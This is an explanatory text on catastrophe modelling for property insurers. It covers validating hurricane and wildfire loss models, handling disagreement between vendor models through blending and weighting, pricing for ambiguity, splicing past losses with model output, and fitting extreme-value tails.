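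Days after California issued that checklist, wildfires destroyed large parts of Pacific Palisades and Altadena in the Los Angeles area. Before the end of January 2025, Moody's estimated an insured loss of $20 billion to $30 billion, KCC about $28 billion, and Verisk, AIR's parent company, $28 billion to $35 billion. CoreLogic's estimate was $35 billion to $45 billion. Later in the year, the reinsurers Munich Re and Swiss Re both put the loss at about $40 billion. Only CoreLogic's range included that figure, and KCC's estimate was about 30% below it. The later totals are also estimates and may change as insurers settle the remaining claims.

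This was a useful test because the firms could not have fitted their models to losses that nobody had yet counted. But, like AIR's quick estimate for Hurricane Andrew, it tested only severity. Each firm started from fires that had already happened, so a model with a rate of one such event in 50 years and a model with a rate of one in 500 years could have produced the same loss estimate.

The fires provide a little evidence about frequency. Suppose a fire disaster this costly has happened once in 50 years. Exactly one event in that time is only 4 × exp(−0.75), or about 1.9, times as likely if the annual rate is 0.02 as it is if the rate is 0.005. Even this overstates the evidence, because the fires are the reason analysts are looking at Los Angeles.

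### Matching a record that the model already used

Florida tests models largely against the same hurricanes that modellers used to build them. Under the commission's standards, modellers use one set of past storms both to calibrate a model (adjust it to fit data) and to validate it (check it). In the public model, each simulated storm starts near the position of a real one, with random changes. Its later changes in speed, direction and intensity come from distributions based on the same storm database. If the model's landfall rates match the record, that mainly shows that the program works as its developers intended. If Florida happened to have half as many Category 5 hurricanes in 125 years as its long-run average would predict, a model fitted to that record would underestimate their frequency and still pass the test.

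Recent submissions show how much modelled losses depend on the historical storm record. Version 8.3 of the public model added the 2022 and 2023 seasons, in which hurricanes Ian, Nicole and Idalia made landfall in Florida. The commission's auditors report that the updated storm record raised the state's average annual loss by 4.2%. The loss also fell by 3.5% because more houses had become old enough for the model to treat them as renovated, for example with a new roof. The combined increase was 0.8%. In the commission's *Verisk Professional Team Report* (2025), the average annual loss in Verisk's model rose by 8.1%, and the largest single increase, 7.7%, came from updating the historical storms and the simulated catalogue.

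Such updates are reasonable, since a modeller shouldn't ignore new storms. But they mean that the loss record and the model are not independent evidence about frequency, and an actuary who treats them as independent will be too confident in the combined estimate.

Modellers often use claims data both to calibrate their models and to validate them. Florida International University does this for its damage functions, using insurers' claims. Moody's does the same with more than $75 billion of claims, restated at current values (Mixides, 2025, *Moody's releases Version 25 of North Atlantic Hurricane Models for insurance applications*).

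A good match on total losses can also hide errors that cancel out. If a model's event rates were half the true rates and its damage estimates were double the true damage, its average annual loss would still be right. Florida's standards are meant to prevent this by requiring the weather, damage and insurance parts of a model each to be sound on its own. They also forbid unjustified adjustments that improve the match for a particular hurricane. The auditors saw no evidence that the public model's developers had deliberately adjusted one part to make up for another.

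One remedy is to fit the model to some of the data and test it on the rest. Florida's Form S-3 helps reviewers check whether a modeller has done this, because it lists the years used for fitting separately from those used for validation. But splitting the record leaves even fewer rare events in each part. Half of Florida's 125-year record would probably contain only one or two Category 5 landfalls.

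Storms that strike after a model is complete provide a better test. Helene and Milton came after the last season in the public model's storm record, so their losses could be used to test its damage estimates. The test would be much less useful if the developers first adjusted the damage functions to the 2024 claims.

### What the tests can show about rare events

An insurer would learn little about the rarest events even from entirely new data. It would need about 300 years without an event to reject an annual rate of 0.01 at the usual 5% significance level (see the previous section).

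Twenty years without the event favour an annual rate of 0.01 over a rate of 0.02 by a factor of only exp(0.2), or about 1.2. An actuary who first considered the two rates equally likely should now give the lower one a probability of about 55%. About 230 years without the event would favour it by a factor of 10. If the event happened once in the 20 years, the evidence would favour the higher rate by a factor of about 1.6.

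Even a long weather record may not reveal that a model underestimates the rate of a rare event. Suppose the model's rate is 0.01 a year, the true rate is 0.02, and the insurer has a 125-year record. The model predicts 1.25 events on average over that period. The insurer would reject the model at the 5% level if the record contained four or more events, which would have a probability of only 3.8% if the model were right. At the true rate, four or more events would occur only 24% of the time, so the insurer would usually miss the error. For a common event, with a modelled rate of 0.2 and a true rate of 0.4, the same test would detect the error about 99% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the error for the rare event, the insurer would need a record of about 900 years.

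Showing that a model's rate is too high is even harder. If the true rate is 0.005 events a year and the model's is 0.01, the strongest possible evidence that the model's rate is too high would be 125 years without an event. That would have a 29% chance of happening even if the model's rate were correct, so no 125-year record could justify rejecting it as too high.

Florida approved all six hurricane models that firms and universities submitted in its latest review round, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Florida okays all six bidders in hurricane model review* (2025). Approval shows that the models met the state's technical standards, but models with very different rates for the worst storms could all have met them.

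## What to do when catastrophe models disagree

An insurer that runs several approved models on the same policies can get very different loss estimates. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Mao, 2014) compared three leading models' estimates of the insured loss from a 1-in-250-year Florida hurricane. EQECAT's 95% uncertainty interval ran from $54 billion to $151 billion, and the other two models' estimates fell within it.

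| Model | Central estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AIR | $93.9bn | $89.9bn to $99.8bn |
| EQECAT | $100.5bn | $53.9bn to $150.9bn |
| RMS | $86.3bn | $65.0bn to $110.0bn |

The highest central estimate was only 17% above the lowest. The uncertainty EQECAT reported around its own estimate was much larger than the differences between the firms' central estimates.

These intervals are hard to compare. In the Casualty Actuarial Society slides, AIR's interval for a 1-in-100-year loss on Florida homes is $48 billion to $53 billion, while another firm, Applied Research Associates, gives $43 billion to $146 billion. AIR's interval is too narrow to include much doubt about event rates, since 125 years of landfalls leave the rate of Category 4 hurricanes uncertain by a factor of about three. The firms probably counted different things as uncertain, so a narrow interval doesn't mean a model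 is better.

A newer comparison covers the Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), which insures property on the Texas coast against wind and hail. TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* gives four models' results for the policies in force on 30 November 2025. The results use long-term event rates and show total losses in a year, excluding claims expenses.

| Measure | Verisk | RMS | Impact Forecasting | Cotality | Highest ÷ lowest |
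|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual loss | $465m | $374m | $323m | $296m | 1.57 |
| 1-in-50-year loss | $4.65bn | $3.86bn | $3.35bn | $3.24bn | 1.44 |
| 1-in-100-year loss | $7.75bn | $6.33bn | $5.39bn | $5.40bn | 1.44 |
| 1-in-1,000-year loss | $21.9bn | $20.2bn | $15.5bn | $13.9bn | 1.57 |

The same gap looks larger when expressed as a frequency. A year with losses of $4.65 billion is a 1-in-50-year event in Verisk's model and roughly a 1-in-80-year event in Cotality's, based on interpolation between Cotality's figures.

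The gap in average annual loss had been only 31% a year earlier. Impact Forecasting did not change its model in the meantime, and its estimate of average annual loss rose by 9% as TWIA insured more property. Verisk and Cotality both released new versions of their models, and Verisk's estimate rose by 20% and Cotality's by 0.4%.

Differences can be at least as large for a single building. When the reinsurer Gen Re ran two models on three locations in North Carolina and Florida, the results often differed by 50% or more.

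### Where the differences come from

Models can produce different losses for the same storm, so some of the gap between them is unrelated to frequency. In an analysis of TWIA's policies by the broker Aon, presented in *2026 Funding* (Murphy 2025), a repeat of the 1900 Galveston hurricane would cost TWIA $9.9 billion according to Verisk's model and $6.6 billion according to RMS's. Both estimates start from the same storm, so the difference must come from the simulated winds and the damage functions.

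The ratios between the models' damage functions vary. In Aon's analysis, which identifies the models only as A to D, model B gives the heaviest damage for newer wood-framed houses, and model C gives the lightest for older ones. TWIA requires stricter building standards and inspections than much of Texas, so a model's statewide assumptions about houses of a given age may not fit the houses TWIA insures.

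The models differ even more on the frequency of extreme winds. Aon calculated that a gust above 170 mph would strike somewhere in TWIA's territory once every 20 years in model D, every 52 in model A, every 61 in model C and every 134 in model B. Storms with such gusts produce 46% of TWIA's average annual hurricane loss in model D but only 16% in model B.

There have been too few past storms to show which model is right. Aon estimates that two or three hurricanes brought such gusts to Texas between 1900 and 2024. If the true rate were one in 20 years, the chance of three or fewer in 125 years would be 13%, and of two or fewer about 5.2%. If it were one in 134 years, the chance of two or more would be 24%, and of three or more about 7%. An insurer using the usual 5% test could not reject either rate, although one is almost seven times the other. The comparison is also rough, because Aon used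 the models' near-term rates, which are meant for present conditions rather than the whole period since 1900.

Firms calculate near-term rates in different ways. Verisk and Cotality both use landfall rates from past years when the sea was warmer than average, but they select different years. RMS combines 13 statistical forecasts of the next five years. Impact Forecasting adjusts its storms for climate trends using research from Columbia University. In TWIA's latest results, choosing near-term rates raises the 1-in-50-year loss by 6% to 9%, much less than the 44% gap between models. The choice used to matter more, raising the average annual loss by 14% in one version of AIR's model and by 40% in one version of RMS's, according to Casualty Actuarial Society slides from 2014.

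### Why longer simulations don't help

Simulating more years reduces random noise but not model uncertainty. For TWIA, Verisk's model gives an annual loss with a standard deviation of $1,626 million, so the standard error of the average would be about $16 million with 10,000 simulated years and $1.6 million with a million. Either way, Verisk's average would be about $169 million higher than Cotality's.

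Impact Forecasting simulates 300,000 years and Verisk simulates 50,000 for the Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund, a state fund that reimburses insurers for part of their hurricane losses. The difference in the number of simulated years doesn't show whose assumptions are better.

Measuring model uncertainty requires changing the model's assumptions. *Climate-Conditioned Cascade Modeling for Multi-Peril Reinsurance* (2026) runs a simulation with 100 alternative sets of parameters, and warns that a small simulation error does not measure uncertainty about the inputs. This method still misses errors shared by all 100 versions of the simulation, such as a wrong equation.

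### Choosing one model or combining several

The simplest response is to pick one model. *Catastrophe Model Blending* (Calder, Couper and Lo, 2013) recommends this when one model is clearly better than the others. The insurer can still run a second model occasionally and investigate any large difference. But an insurer that can choose freely may be tempted to pick the model that estimates the lowest losses, which the rating agency S&P calls "model shopping".

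If several models are credible, the insurer can combine their results. One method, severity blending, averages the losses at each return period, so 1-in-100-year losses of $200 million and $300 million from two models become $250 million. Another method, frequency blending, averages the annual frequencies at each size of loss.

Suppose one model gives a certain loss a rate of 1/100 a year and another gives it a rate of 1/50. The average rate is (0.01 + 0.02) ÷ 2 = 0.015, or one in 67 years. Averaging the return periods instead gives (100 + 50) ÷ 2 = 75 years, a rate of only 0.0133. If the insurer considers the models equally likely to be right, one in 67 years is the correct answer, because 100 simulated years from each model would contain, on average, three such losses in 200 years.

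The error from averaging return periods grows as the models disagree more. For the Texas gusts, averaging the four models' rates gives about one in 43 years, while averaging their return periods gives 67 years. Guy Carpenter's *Managing Catastrophe Model Uncertainty, Issues and Challenges* lists averaging return periods as an option, but an insurer that does so will understate the frequency whenever the models differ.

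Calder and colleagues justify averaging frequencies with a formula from probability theory. If P(A) and P(B) are the probabilities that models A and B are right, the probability of a loss X is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | B) × P(B).

An insurer can get the same result by mixing the event sets. If it gives the two models equal weight, it halves every event's rate and puts both sets into one event loss table. Mao gives an example with seven events in each model. The table below compares the mixed set with a simple average of losses.

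| Rate of a loss at least this large | Model A | Model B | Average of losses | Mixed events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5,000 | 3,504 | 4,252 | 4,986 |
| 0.02 | 4,400 | 2,900 | 3,650 | 4,200 |
| 0.04 | 4,200 | 2,700 | 3,450 | 2,900 |
| 0.06 | 3,121 | 2,189 | 2,655 | 2,189 |

Both methods give an average annual loss of 199, but the mixed list gives higher figures for rare losses and lower figures for more common ones. Averaging losses produces nothing larger than 4,252, although model A contains five larger events. The mixed list keeps those events at half their original rate. The gap between the methods is often smaller in practice. In the Casualty Actuarial Society's example, based on 400,000 simulated years, they differ by about 1% for the 1-in-100-year loss and by 9% for the 1-in-10,000-year loss.

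When models list events by simulated year, an insurer can combine them by sampling whole years from each. RMS's *Will it Blend?* describes a 70/30 blend that takes 7,000 years at random from one model and 3,000 from another. The insurer can then apply reinsurance terms to each event and add up the losses of different business units, neither of which is possible with an averaged loss curve. But the weights must be the same at every return period, and they are hard to vary by region because one hurricane may strike several regions.

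An analyst can also keep one model's events and scale their losses to resemble another model's results, but this can distort the geography. If most of the first model's large losses are in Florida and most of the second's are in Texas, the scaled model will match the second model's total but still place most of the large losses in Florida.

All these methods require models that estimate the same thing. For example, averaging a model that includes storm surge with one that excludes it gives a figure for neither wind alone nor wind and surge together.

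### Setting the weights

RMS describes three ways to weight models. An insurer can weight them equally, favour those that match its claims, or have experts score their components. Matching claims mostly tests damage estimates, not event rates (see the previous section). Scoring components requires scientific knowledge that many insurers don't have. Equal weights avoid both problems, but with only three or four models, a single outlier can shift the average a lot.

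The Florida Hurricane Catastrophe Fund's *2026 Ratemaking Formula Report* (2026) handles outliers by ranking six models by expected loss and giving them weights of 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A model's weight depends on how close it ranks to the middle, not on any test of its quality. This limits the damage from one bad model, but if the model with the highest expected loss were the only accurate one, it would still get a weight of 5%. The Florida Senate's *SB 1448* (2026), as filed, would require the fund to average the results of all models that the state's commission has accepted.

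TWIA has used different weights every year since 2021. Applying each year's weights to the latest long-term results shows how much they matter.

| Season | Weights | 1-in-50-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | RMS 50%, Verisk 50% | $4.26bn |
| 2022 | 25% each | $3.78bn |
| 2023 | RMS 100% | $3.86bn |
| 2024 | RMS 75%, Verisk 25% | $4.06bn |
| 2025 | Impact Forecasting 50%, RMS 25%, Cotality 25% | $3.45bn |
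| 2026 | RMS 30%, Impact Forecasting 30%, Verisk 20%, Cotality 20% | $3.74bn |

The highest result is 23% above the lowest, even though all the results use the same policies and four models. The 2026 figure matches one in a filing with the Texas Department of Insurance, although the filing's text mislabels it as a 1-in-100-year loss. Adding 15% for claims expenses gives $4.3 billion, which TWIA (2026) adopted as its minimum funding for the season. Since the weights can change that minimum by hundreds of millions of dollars, an insurer should choose them before it sees the results and record its reasons.

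### Errors that the models share

Averaging reduces errors only to the extent that they are independent. If each of n models has a standard error of σ and the correlation between any two models' errors is ρ, the standard error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n).

Suppose four models each have a standard error of 40%. If their errors are independent, the average has a standard error of 20%. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, the average has a standard error of 32%, and adding more such models could not reduce it below 28%.

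Nobody knows the true correlation, but it is probably high for event rates, because modelling firms fit their hurricane rates to the same official storm database. Cotality's 2025 version uses that record through 2023, and RMS's 2025 version added the 2021 and 2022 seasons. An unusually quiet record would tend to make every firm's rates too low. Guy Carpenter recommends using several models in most cases, but accepts that this can't overcome the limits of the historical data, which it considers the main source of uncertainty. It expects more benefit where firms have made separate choices, for example about equations or damage data.

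Two Texas hurricanes show the difference. Aon restated TWIA's losses at current values and ran both storms through the Verisk and RMS models.

| Hurricane | Restated loss | Verisk | RMS | Average of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvey (2017) | $1.98bn | $2.47bn | $1.51bn | $1.99bn |
| Ike (2008) | $4.25bn | $1.64bn | $1.13bn | $1.39bn |

The average of the two models was almost exactly right for Harvey, because one model was too high and the other too low, but it was far too low for Ike, because both models were. The restated losses rest on the assumption that TWIA would bear the same share of the industry's loss as it did originally, which may exaggerate the figure for Ike.

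Aon found a similar pattern across the industry. For hurricanes that struck the United States from 2017 to 2022, actual losses were 1.4, 1.5 and 1.2 times the estimates from three unnamed models, and 1.4 times the estimate from a blend of them. Part of the shortfall came from costs the models left out, such as claims expenses. No weighted average of the models could have removed the shortfall, because all three were too low.

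Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

### Charging for the disagreement

After averaging its models, an insurer usually sets prices as if the resulting probabilities were known. Economists call uncertainty about probabilities "ambiguity". In surveys that Dietz and Niehörster review, actuaries and underwriters quoted higher prices for ambiguous risks than for risks with known probabilities. Many used a rule of thumb, such as adding 25%.

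Dietz and Niehörster wanted to replace such rules with a calculation. In their method, the premium is the expected loss, averaged across all models, plus the annual cost of the extra capital the insurer must hold. The amount of that capital depends on the insurer's attitude to ambiguity, which they represent by a number α between 0 and 1.

To set its capital, the insurer takes the highest and lowest probabilities that the models give for a loss larger than a given amount of capital. It multiplies the highest by α and the lowest by 1 − α, and adds the results. It then holds the smallest amount of capital for which this weighted probability is no more than a chosen limit, here 0.5% a year. Suppose the models' probabilities of a loss larger than the capital range from 0.1% to 0.8%. With α at 0.5, the weighted probability is 0.45%, so the capital is sufficient. With α at 1, it is 0.8%, which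 exceeds the limit, so the insurer must hold more.

They applied this to about five million Florida homes, using 15 models of hurricane activity derived from climate models and statistical relationships. Each hurricane model supplied event rates for the same simplified RMS loss model, so all 15 versions had the same damage functions. The cost of capital was 10% a year. The premiums for the two blends below are calculated from the increases that Dietz and Niehörster say each would need to match the premium at α = 0.5.

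| Method | Annual premium |
|---|---|
| Model with the lowest premium, used alone | $8.8bn |
| Averaged frequencies | about $9.8bn |
| Averaged losses | about $10.5bn |
| α = 0.5 | $11.3bn |
| α = 1 | $13.6bn |
| Model with the highest premium, used alone | $16.3bn |

Of the $11.3 billion, $3.8 billion is the expected loss, and the other $7.5 billion pays for capital. Moving from α = 0.5 to complete caution raises the premium by 20%. Both kinds of averaging give premiums below the α = 0.5 level, which Dietz and Niehörster treat as neutral. They conclude that averaging can imply little aversion to ambiguity. In their 2019 working paper, they wrote that insurers that use averaging set prices as if they sought ambiguity, but they later softened this claim.

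Their second case concerns 3,000 low-income homes in Dominica, with one set of storms and six possible damage functions. A premium based on averaged frequencies would match the α = 0.5 premium only if the insurer gave the most pessimistic damage function a weight of more than 69%.

The choice of benchmark affects these findings. An α of 0.5 is neutral only if the models are spread symmetrically around a central one, and the Florida set contains a very pessimistic outlier. Without that outlier, averaging losses gives a premium of $10.11 billion, slightly above the $10.07 billion at α = 0.5, although averaging frequencies still gives only $9.3 billion. The method also bases capital on the two most extreme probabilities, even if the models behind them are implausible, so one badly built model could raise the price for every customer.

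Some practitioners favour averaging the models' frequencies. Calder and colleagues argue that this already includes the uncertainty between models, because the mixed distribution contains the severe events of the pessimistic ones, and the insurer's capital calculation takes these into account. Whether this is enough depends on the insurer. Averaging treats equal belief in rates of 1% and 2% the same as a known rate of 1.5%. That is fine for an insurer that cares only about the overall probability of ruin, but one that dislikes being unsure of that probability would want more capital in the first case.

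Averaging also makes prices more stable when firms update their models. TWIA's average annual loss rose by 20% in Verisk's model over the latest year, but by 9% in an equal-weighted average of all four models. Mao reports that the rating agency A.M. Best starts from a straight average when an insurer submits results from several models. Gen Re is more sceptical and warns that mechanical averaging can leave premiums too low to pay for losses over time. It advises underwriters to find out why the models differ on a particular building.

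Dietz and Niehörster also average the models to get the expected loss, but they disagree with the practitioners about capital. An insurer can use the average for the expected loss and then check its capital against each model separately. For example, TWIA's blended 1-in-50-year loss of $3.74 billion is roughly a 1-in-40-year loss in Verisk's model and a 1-in-61-year loss in Cotality's. If TWIA had only enough funding to cover the blended loss, its annual chance of running out of money would be about 2.5% under Verisk's model. If its board could not accept that risk, TWIA would need more funding, unless the board had good reason to think Verisk's model was wrong.

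## Using past losses for smaller events and the model for larger ones

An insurer that has chosen a model, or a blend of several, still has its own claims data, which are most useful for common events. Splicing uses historical losses below a chosen size threshold and model output above it. The Actuarial Standards Board's draft standard gives this method as an example. Splicing suits severe thunderstorms, which bring hail, tornadoes and straight-line winds, because American insurers pay for many moderate ones every year but for an enormous outbreak only occasionally.

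The excess wind procedure also separated unusual years from the rest, but it then averaged the excess over the same short record. Splicing takes the excess from a model instead. Lalonde (2013), in *Blending Historical Data and Models*, calculates the expected loss per house as

A × (1 + B) + C.

A is the ordinary loss per house, B is the ratio of catastrophe losses below the threshold to ordinary losses, and C is the model's average annual loss per house above the threshold.

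### The Georgia example

Lalonde applied the formula to an insurer in Georgia with 330,000 house-years of exposure (a house-year is one house insured for one year). Its ordinary losses were $150 million a year, or $454.55 per house. Lalonde used three thresholds for annual catastrophe losses. In the model, these losses had a 5% chance of exceeding $150 million, a 10% chance of exceeding $82 million and a 20% chance of exceeding $44 million. For the $150 million threshold, B is 0.284259 and C is $38.43, so the total is 454.55 × 1.284259 + 38.43, or about $622 per house.

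| Threshold | Catastrophes from history | Catastrophes from model | Catastrophe load | Printed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (history only) | $166.65 | $0 | $166.65 | $621.20 |
| $150m | $129.21 | $38.43 | $167.64 | $622.18 |
| $82m | $105.58 | $52.94 | $158.52 | $613.25 |
| $44m | $83.40 | $68.88 | $152.28 | $606.83 |
| Zero (model only) | $0 | $136.66 | $136.66 | $591.21 |

Adding $454.55 to each catastrophe load reproduces the printed totals to within a cent, except in the $82 million row, where the correct total is $613.07.

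The catastrophe load is 22% higher with history alone than with the model alone. The total is only 5% higher because ordinary losses, which are the same in every row, make up about three-quarters of each total.

The two sources disagree mostly about smaller losses, for which a 20-year record is the better guide. Subtracting one row from another gives $83.40 per house from history and $67.78 from the model for losses below $44 million. Above $150 million, the figures are almost equal, at $37.44 from history and $38.43 from the model. That match may be luck, since a 20-year record should contain only about one year that bad.

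The $150 million threshold gives a higher total than either source alone because splicing uses historical losses below the threshold, where they were higher than the model's, and modeled losses above it, where they were slightly higher than the historical ones.

Lalonde worked for AIR, which sold the storm model, and did not name the insurer, so outsiders can't check the record behind these figures. AIR's parent company, Verisk, later published a similar example for a hypothetical insurer in Missouri, with the opposite pattern. History alone gave an expected loss of $101.4 million, the model alone gave $115 million, and splicing gave $111.2 million. Losses above the threshold averaged about $5 million a year in the insurer's record and $15 million in the model. If the model was right, this insurer had been lucky, and a rate based on its history alone would have been too low.

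### Removing large losses or capping them

An insurer can remove large losses from its history in two ways, and each requires a different model figure. Suppose the threshold is $200 million. Event A in the first section's invented portfolio has a rate of 0.01 and a loss of $1,000 million, so it should contribute $10 million a year to the load.

If the insurer removes every event above $200 million from its history, the model must supply the whole loss, 0.01 × $1,000 million. If the insurer instead caps those events at $200 million, its history still includes the first $200 million of each one, so the model should supply only the excess, 0.01 × $800 million. Adding the whole loss to the capped history would count the first $200 million twice.

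| Treatment of history | Model adds | Long-run average from history | From model | Total for event A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove large events | Whole loss | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Cap large events | Excess only | $2m | $8m | $10m |
| Cap large events | Whole loss | $2m | $10m | $12m |
| Remove large events | Excess only | $0 | $8m | $8m |

The third row counts the first $200 million twice, and the fourth leaves it out.

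The two correct methods agree only in the long run. There is an 82% chance that event A never happened in a 20-year record. In that case, capping gives $8 million, all from the model. If the event happened once, capping gives $18 million, with $10 million from history ($200 million ÷ 20) and $8 million from the model. Removal gives $10 million in both cases, because it takes the event's frequency entirely from the model. Removal is therefore steadier, but it relies more on the model's rate.

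Lalonde describes large losses in the table as excluded, which could mean either capping them at the threshold or dropping the whole years in which they occurred. Verisk's later version clearly uses capping. If Lalonde dropped whole years from the historical record but added only the modeled losses above the $150 million threshold, the result would be about $23 per house too low for each year dropped ($150 million ÷ 20 years ÷ 330,000 houses). An actuary reviewing a spliced rate should ask which method the insurer used for the historical losses and which for the modeled ones.

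### Choosing the threshold

The threshold should be no higher than the loss size at which the record stops being informative. On average, a 20-year record contains four years with losses above the 1-in-5-year level, two above the 1-in-10-year level and one above the 1-in-20-year level. Verisk's Missouri insurer chose the 1-in-5-year level because its loss experience was much more volatile at higher levels.

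*Severe Convective Storm Burning Cost*, an article by Münch for the reinsurer PartnerRe, uses industry data to calculate Alabama's average insured storm loss. The average is about $900 million a year for 2011 to 2020 but $300 million for 2012 to 2021, mainly because the second period leaves out the tornado outbreak of April 2011. PartnerRe's model gives a long-run average of $750 million a year, of which 38%, or about $285 million, comes from events rarer than one in ten years. An insurer that added this $285 million to the 2011–2020 average without first removing or capping the outbreak would get almost $1.2 billion.

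Leaving out 2011 lowers the national average only from $27 billion to $24 billion. A national insurer can therefore rely on its past losses up to a higher return period than an insurer that operates only in Alabama.

Capping historical losses makes rates steadier. Davis, Gotham and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporation of Flood and Other Catastrophe Model Results into Pricing and Underwriting*, describe a sample flood insurer whose largest loss in fifteen years came in the final year and was close to the 1-in-50-year level. Including that year raised the rate based on history alone by 48%. It also raised the average annual loss by 44%, from $4.5 million to $6.4 million. If the insurer had capped that year's loss at $13.1 million, the loss in its second-worst year, the average would have risen by only 13%.

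A lower threshold reduces the random error from a short record, but it makes the result depend more on the model. The table shows this for the invented portfolio, which has an average annual loss of $22 million. The insurer has a 20-year record and caps each event's loss at the threshold. The last two columns give the typical error (the root mean square error) if all the model's event rates are 50% or 100% too high.

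| Threshold | Average from history | Standard error of that average | Average from model | Error if rates are 50% too high | Error if rates are 100% too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (history only) | $22m | $24.2m | $0 | $24.2m | $24.2m |
| $200m | $14m | $10.2m | $8m | $11.0m | $13.0m |
| $20m | $5m | $2.2m | $17m | $8.8m | $17.1m |
| Zero (model only) | $0 | $0 | $22m | $11.0m | $22.0m |

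The $20 million threshold is better if the model's rates are 50% too high, and the $200 million threshold is better if they are 100% too high. To choose sensibly between them, an insurer needs some idea of how wrong its model might be.

The threshold should also be high enough for the model to be reliable above it. Thunderstorm models are weakest for small, frequent events. Hornack, Schmidt and Filimonov (2025), in *Developing Rates for the Severe Convective Storm Peril in Property Insurance*, explain that extreme conditions may affect a strip only a few hundred feet wide, and that many small losses are missing from the industry data that modellers use. The commercial models available at the time used data only through 2018 and produced average annual losses well below recent industry losses. According to the legal news site Mondaq, an NAIC centre that advises regulators reported in spring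 2026 that models still had not captured the full risk from these storms.

Some perils may have no credible model to combine with past losses. Davis and colleagues surveyed 11 Canadian insurers in 2017 and found that most relied only on their own adjusted loss history for wildfire and sewer back-up.

When a thunderstorm model is weak, many insurers scale its output instead of splicing it with past losses. The Casualty Actuarial Society's *Rising Severe Convective Storm Losses Challenge Insurance Pricing Model* describes scaling as an industry standard, and splicing is not among the four common methods that Hornack and colleagues list. In their example, an insurer divides its actual storm losses by the modelled losses for each of ten years. The average ratio is 1.24, so the insurer raises its modelled loss for 2025 from $131 million to $162 million. Without 2022, when the ratio was 2.16, the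 average would be 1.13.

Scaling is simple, but it applies one factor to losses of every size. If the model underestimates losses from ordinary hailstorms but accurately estimates those from major tornado outbreaks, scaling will make the outbreak losses too high. Splicing would correct the hailstorm losses without changing the outbreak losses.

Insurers that set the threshold from the model's own curve have a further problem if the curve is out of date. Lalonde described 2011, when American thunderstorms cost insurers more than $26 billion, as an anomaly rather than a new norm. Sabbatelli-Goodyer (2026), of Moody's, writes that annual losses have exceeded $50 billion in recent years. More houses and higher repair costs explain much of the increase, and a model run on current exposure should account for both. But if the model still underestimates losses, actual losses will exceed its 1-in-5-year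 level more often than one year in five.

An insurer can test for this by counting the years in its record with losses above the model's 1-in-5-year level. If the model is right and years are independent, a 20-year record has only about a 3% chance of containing eight or more such years. A count that high would be a good reason to distrust the model at the threshold, and probably above it too.

The insurer should then repeat the calculation with several thresholds, as Lalonde did. In Georgia, lowering the threshold from $150 million to $44 million reduced the catastrophe load by 9%. A much larger change would mean that past losses and the model give different estimates for losses between those thresholds, and the insurer should find out why before choosing a threshold.

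### Gaps at the join

Some losses can be missing from both the historical record and the model. PCS now records thunderstorm outbreaks only if they cost the industry more than $25 million. Verisk estimates that losses from outbreaks outside this record, most of them small, make up about 52% of all thunderstorm losses.

Verisk offers one set of simulated storms that includes these smaller outbreaks and another that includes only catastrophes. Suppose an insurer pays $10 million a year for small hailstorms. If it removes all wind and hail claims from its ordinary losses and then uses the catastrophe-only set, its rate leaves out the $10 million. If it keeps those claims in and uses the full set without a threshold, it counts them twice. Münch faced the same gap when comparing PCS losses with PartnerRe's model, and replaced all PCS losses below $25 million with modelled ones.

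The insurer must also measure past and modelled losses on the same basis when applying the threshold. It should use restated past losses, not the original ones. If its past losses include adjusters' fees, it should add these fees to the modelled losses before comparing them with the threshold.

### Annual totals and single events

A threshold can apply to single events or to a year's total, and an insurer must use the same kind for its history and its model. The difference is large for thunderstorms. PCS recorded 23 thunderstorm catastrophes in 2011, and Lalonde reports that the costliest caused losses of $7.3 billion. A $10 billion threshold for single events would keep all of that year's thunderstorm losses in the historical data. If the same threshold applied to annual totals, only the first $10 billion would stay there, and the model would have to cover more than $16 billion.

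An insurer will count some losses twice if it caps each event in its history at the threshold but uses the model to estimate how much each year's total loss exceeds that threshold. In the invented portfolio, with a threshold of $200 million, this adds about $0.4 million to the correct average of $22 million, because few years have more than one event. The error could be much larger for an insurer that pays for dozens of storms a year.

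Lalonde's thresholds are annual totals, so the $150 million threshold is not a cutoff above which the model supplies each storm. A year with four storms of $50 million each would exceed it.

### Fitting a tail instead of using a model

An insurer without a suitable model can fit a statistical distribution to its largest losses and use that distribution above the threshold. Gogol did something similar in 1994, estimating severity distributions from the 41 years of catastrophe losses described earlier. Albrecher and Beirlant (2025) review modern versions in *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry*. In the statistical literature, "splicing" often means joining one distribution for ordinary losses to another for large ones.

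The usual starting point is a Pareto distribution. If a loss is above the threshold t, the chance that it also exceeds a larger amount x is

(x ÷ t)^(−1/ξ).

The extreme value index, ξ, measures how heavy the tail is. If ξ is 0.5, 1% of the losses above the threshold are more than ten times the threshold, and the share rises to 5.6% if ξ is 0.8. The insurer also needs to know how often losses exceed the threshold, which it usually gets from its own record.

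The average excess over the threshold is t × ξ ÷ (1 − ξ), which rises quickly as ξ approaches 1. With a threshold of $200 million, it is $800 million if ξ is 0.8 and $1,800 million if ξ is 0.9. With 20 large losses, the standard error of ξ would be about 0.18, so the insurer could not tell the two apart. If ξ is 1 or more, the average is infinite. Albrecher and Beirlant cite marine liability claims with estimates of ξ between 0.8 and 1.1, so the average may not be finite.

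Losses have limits, such as the total value of the insured buildings, and an insurer can build one into the distribution. Albrecher and Beirlant do this for German floods from 1980 to 2013. They measure each year's loss as a share of the value of the country's buildings and estimate a maximum of 0.28%. That estimate uses only 34 annual losses, so an insurer should be cautious about treating larger losses as impossible. Albrecher and Beirlant also describe distributions whose tails fall away gradually, without a fixed maximum, and fit one to Norwegian fire claims.

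Fitting a tail to the largest recorded losses avoids a catastrophe model's assumptions about wind, shaking and damage, but requires assuming that the same pattern continues for larger losses. Simple versions also assume that losses are independent and that conditions stay the same, despite climate change and new housing.

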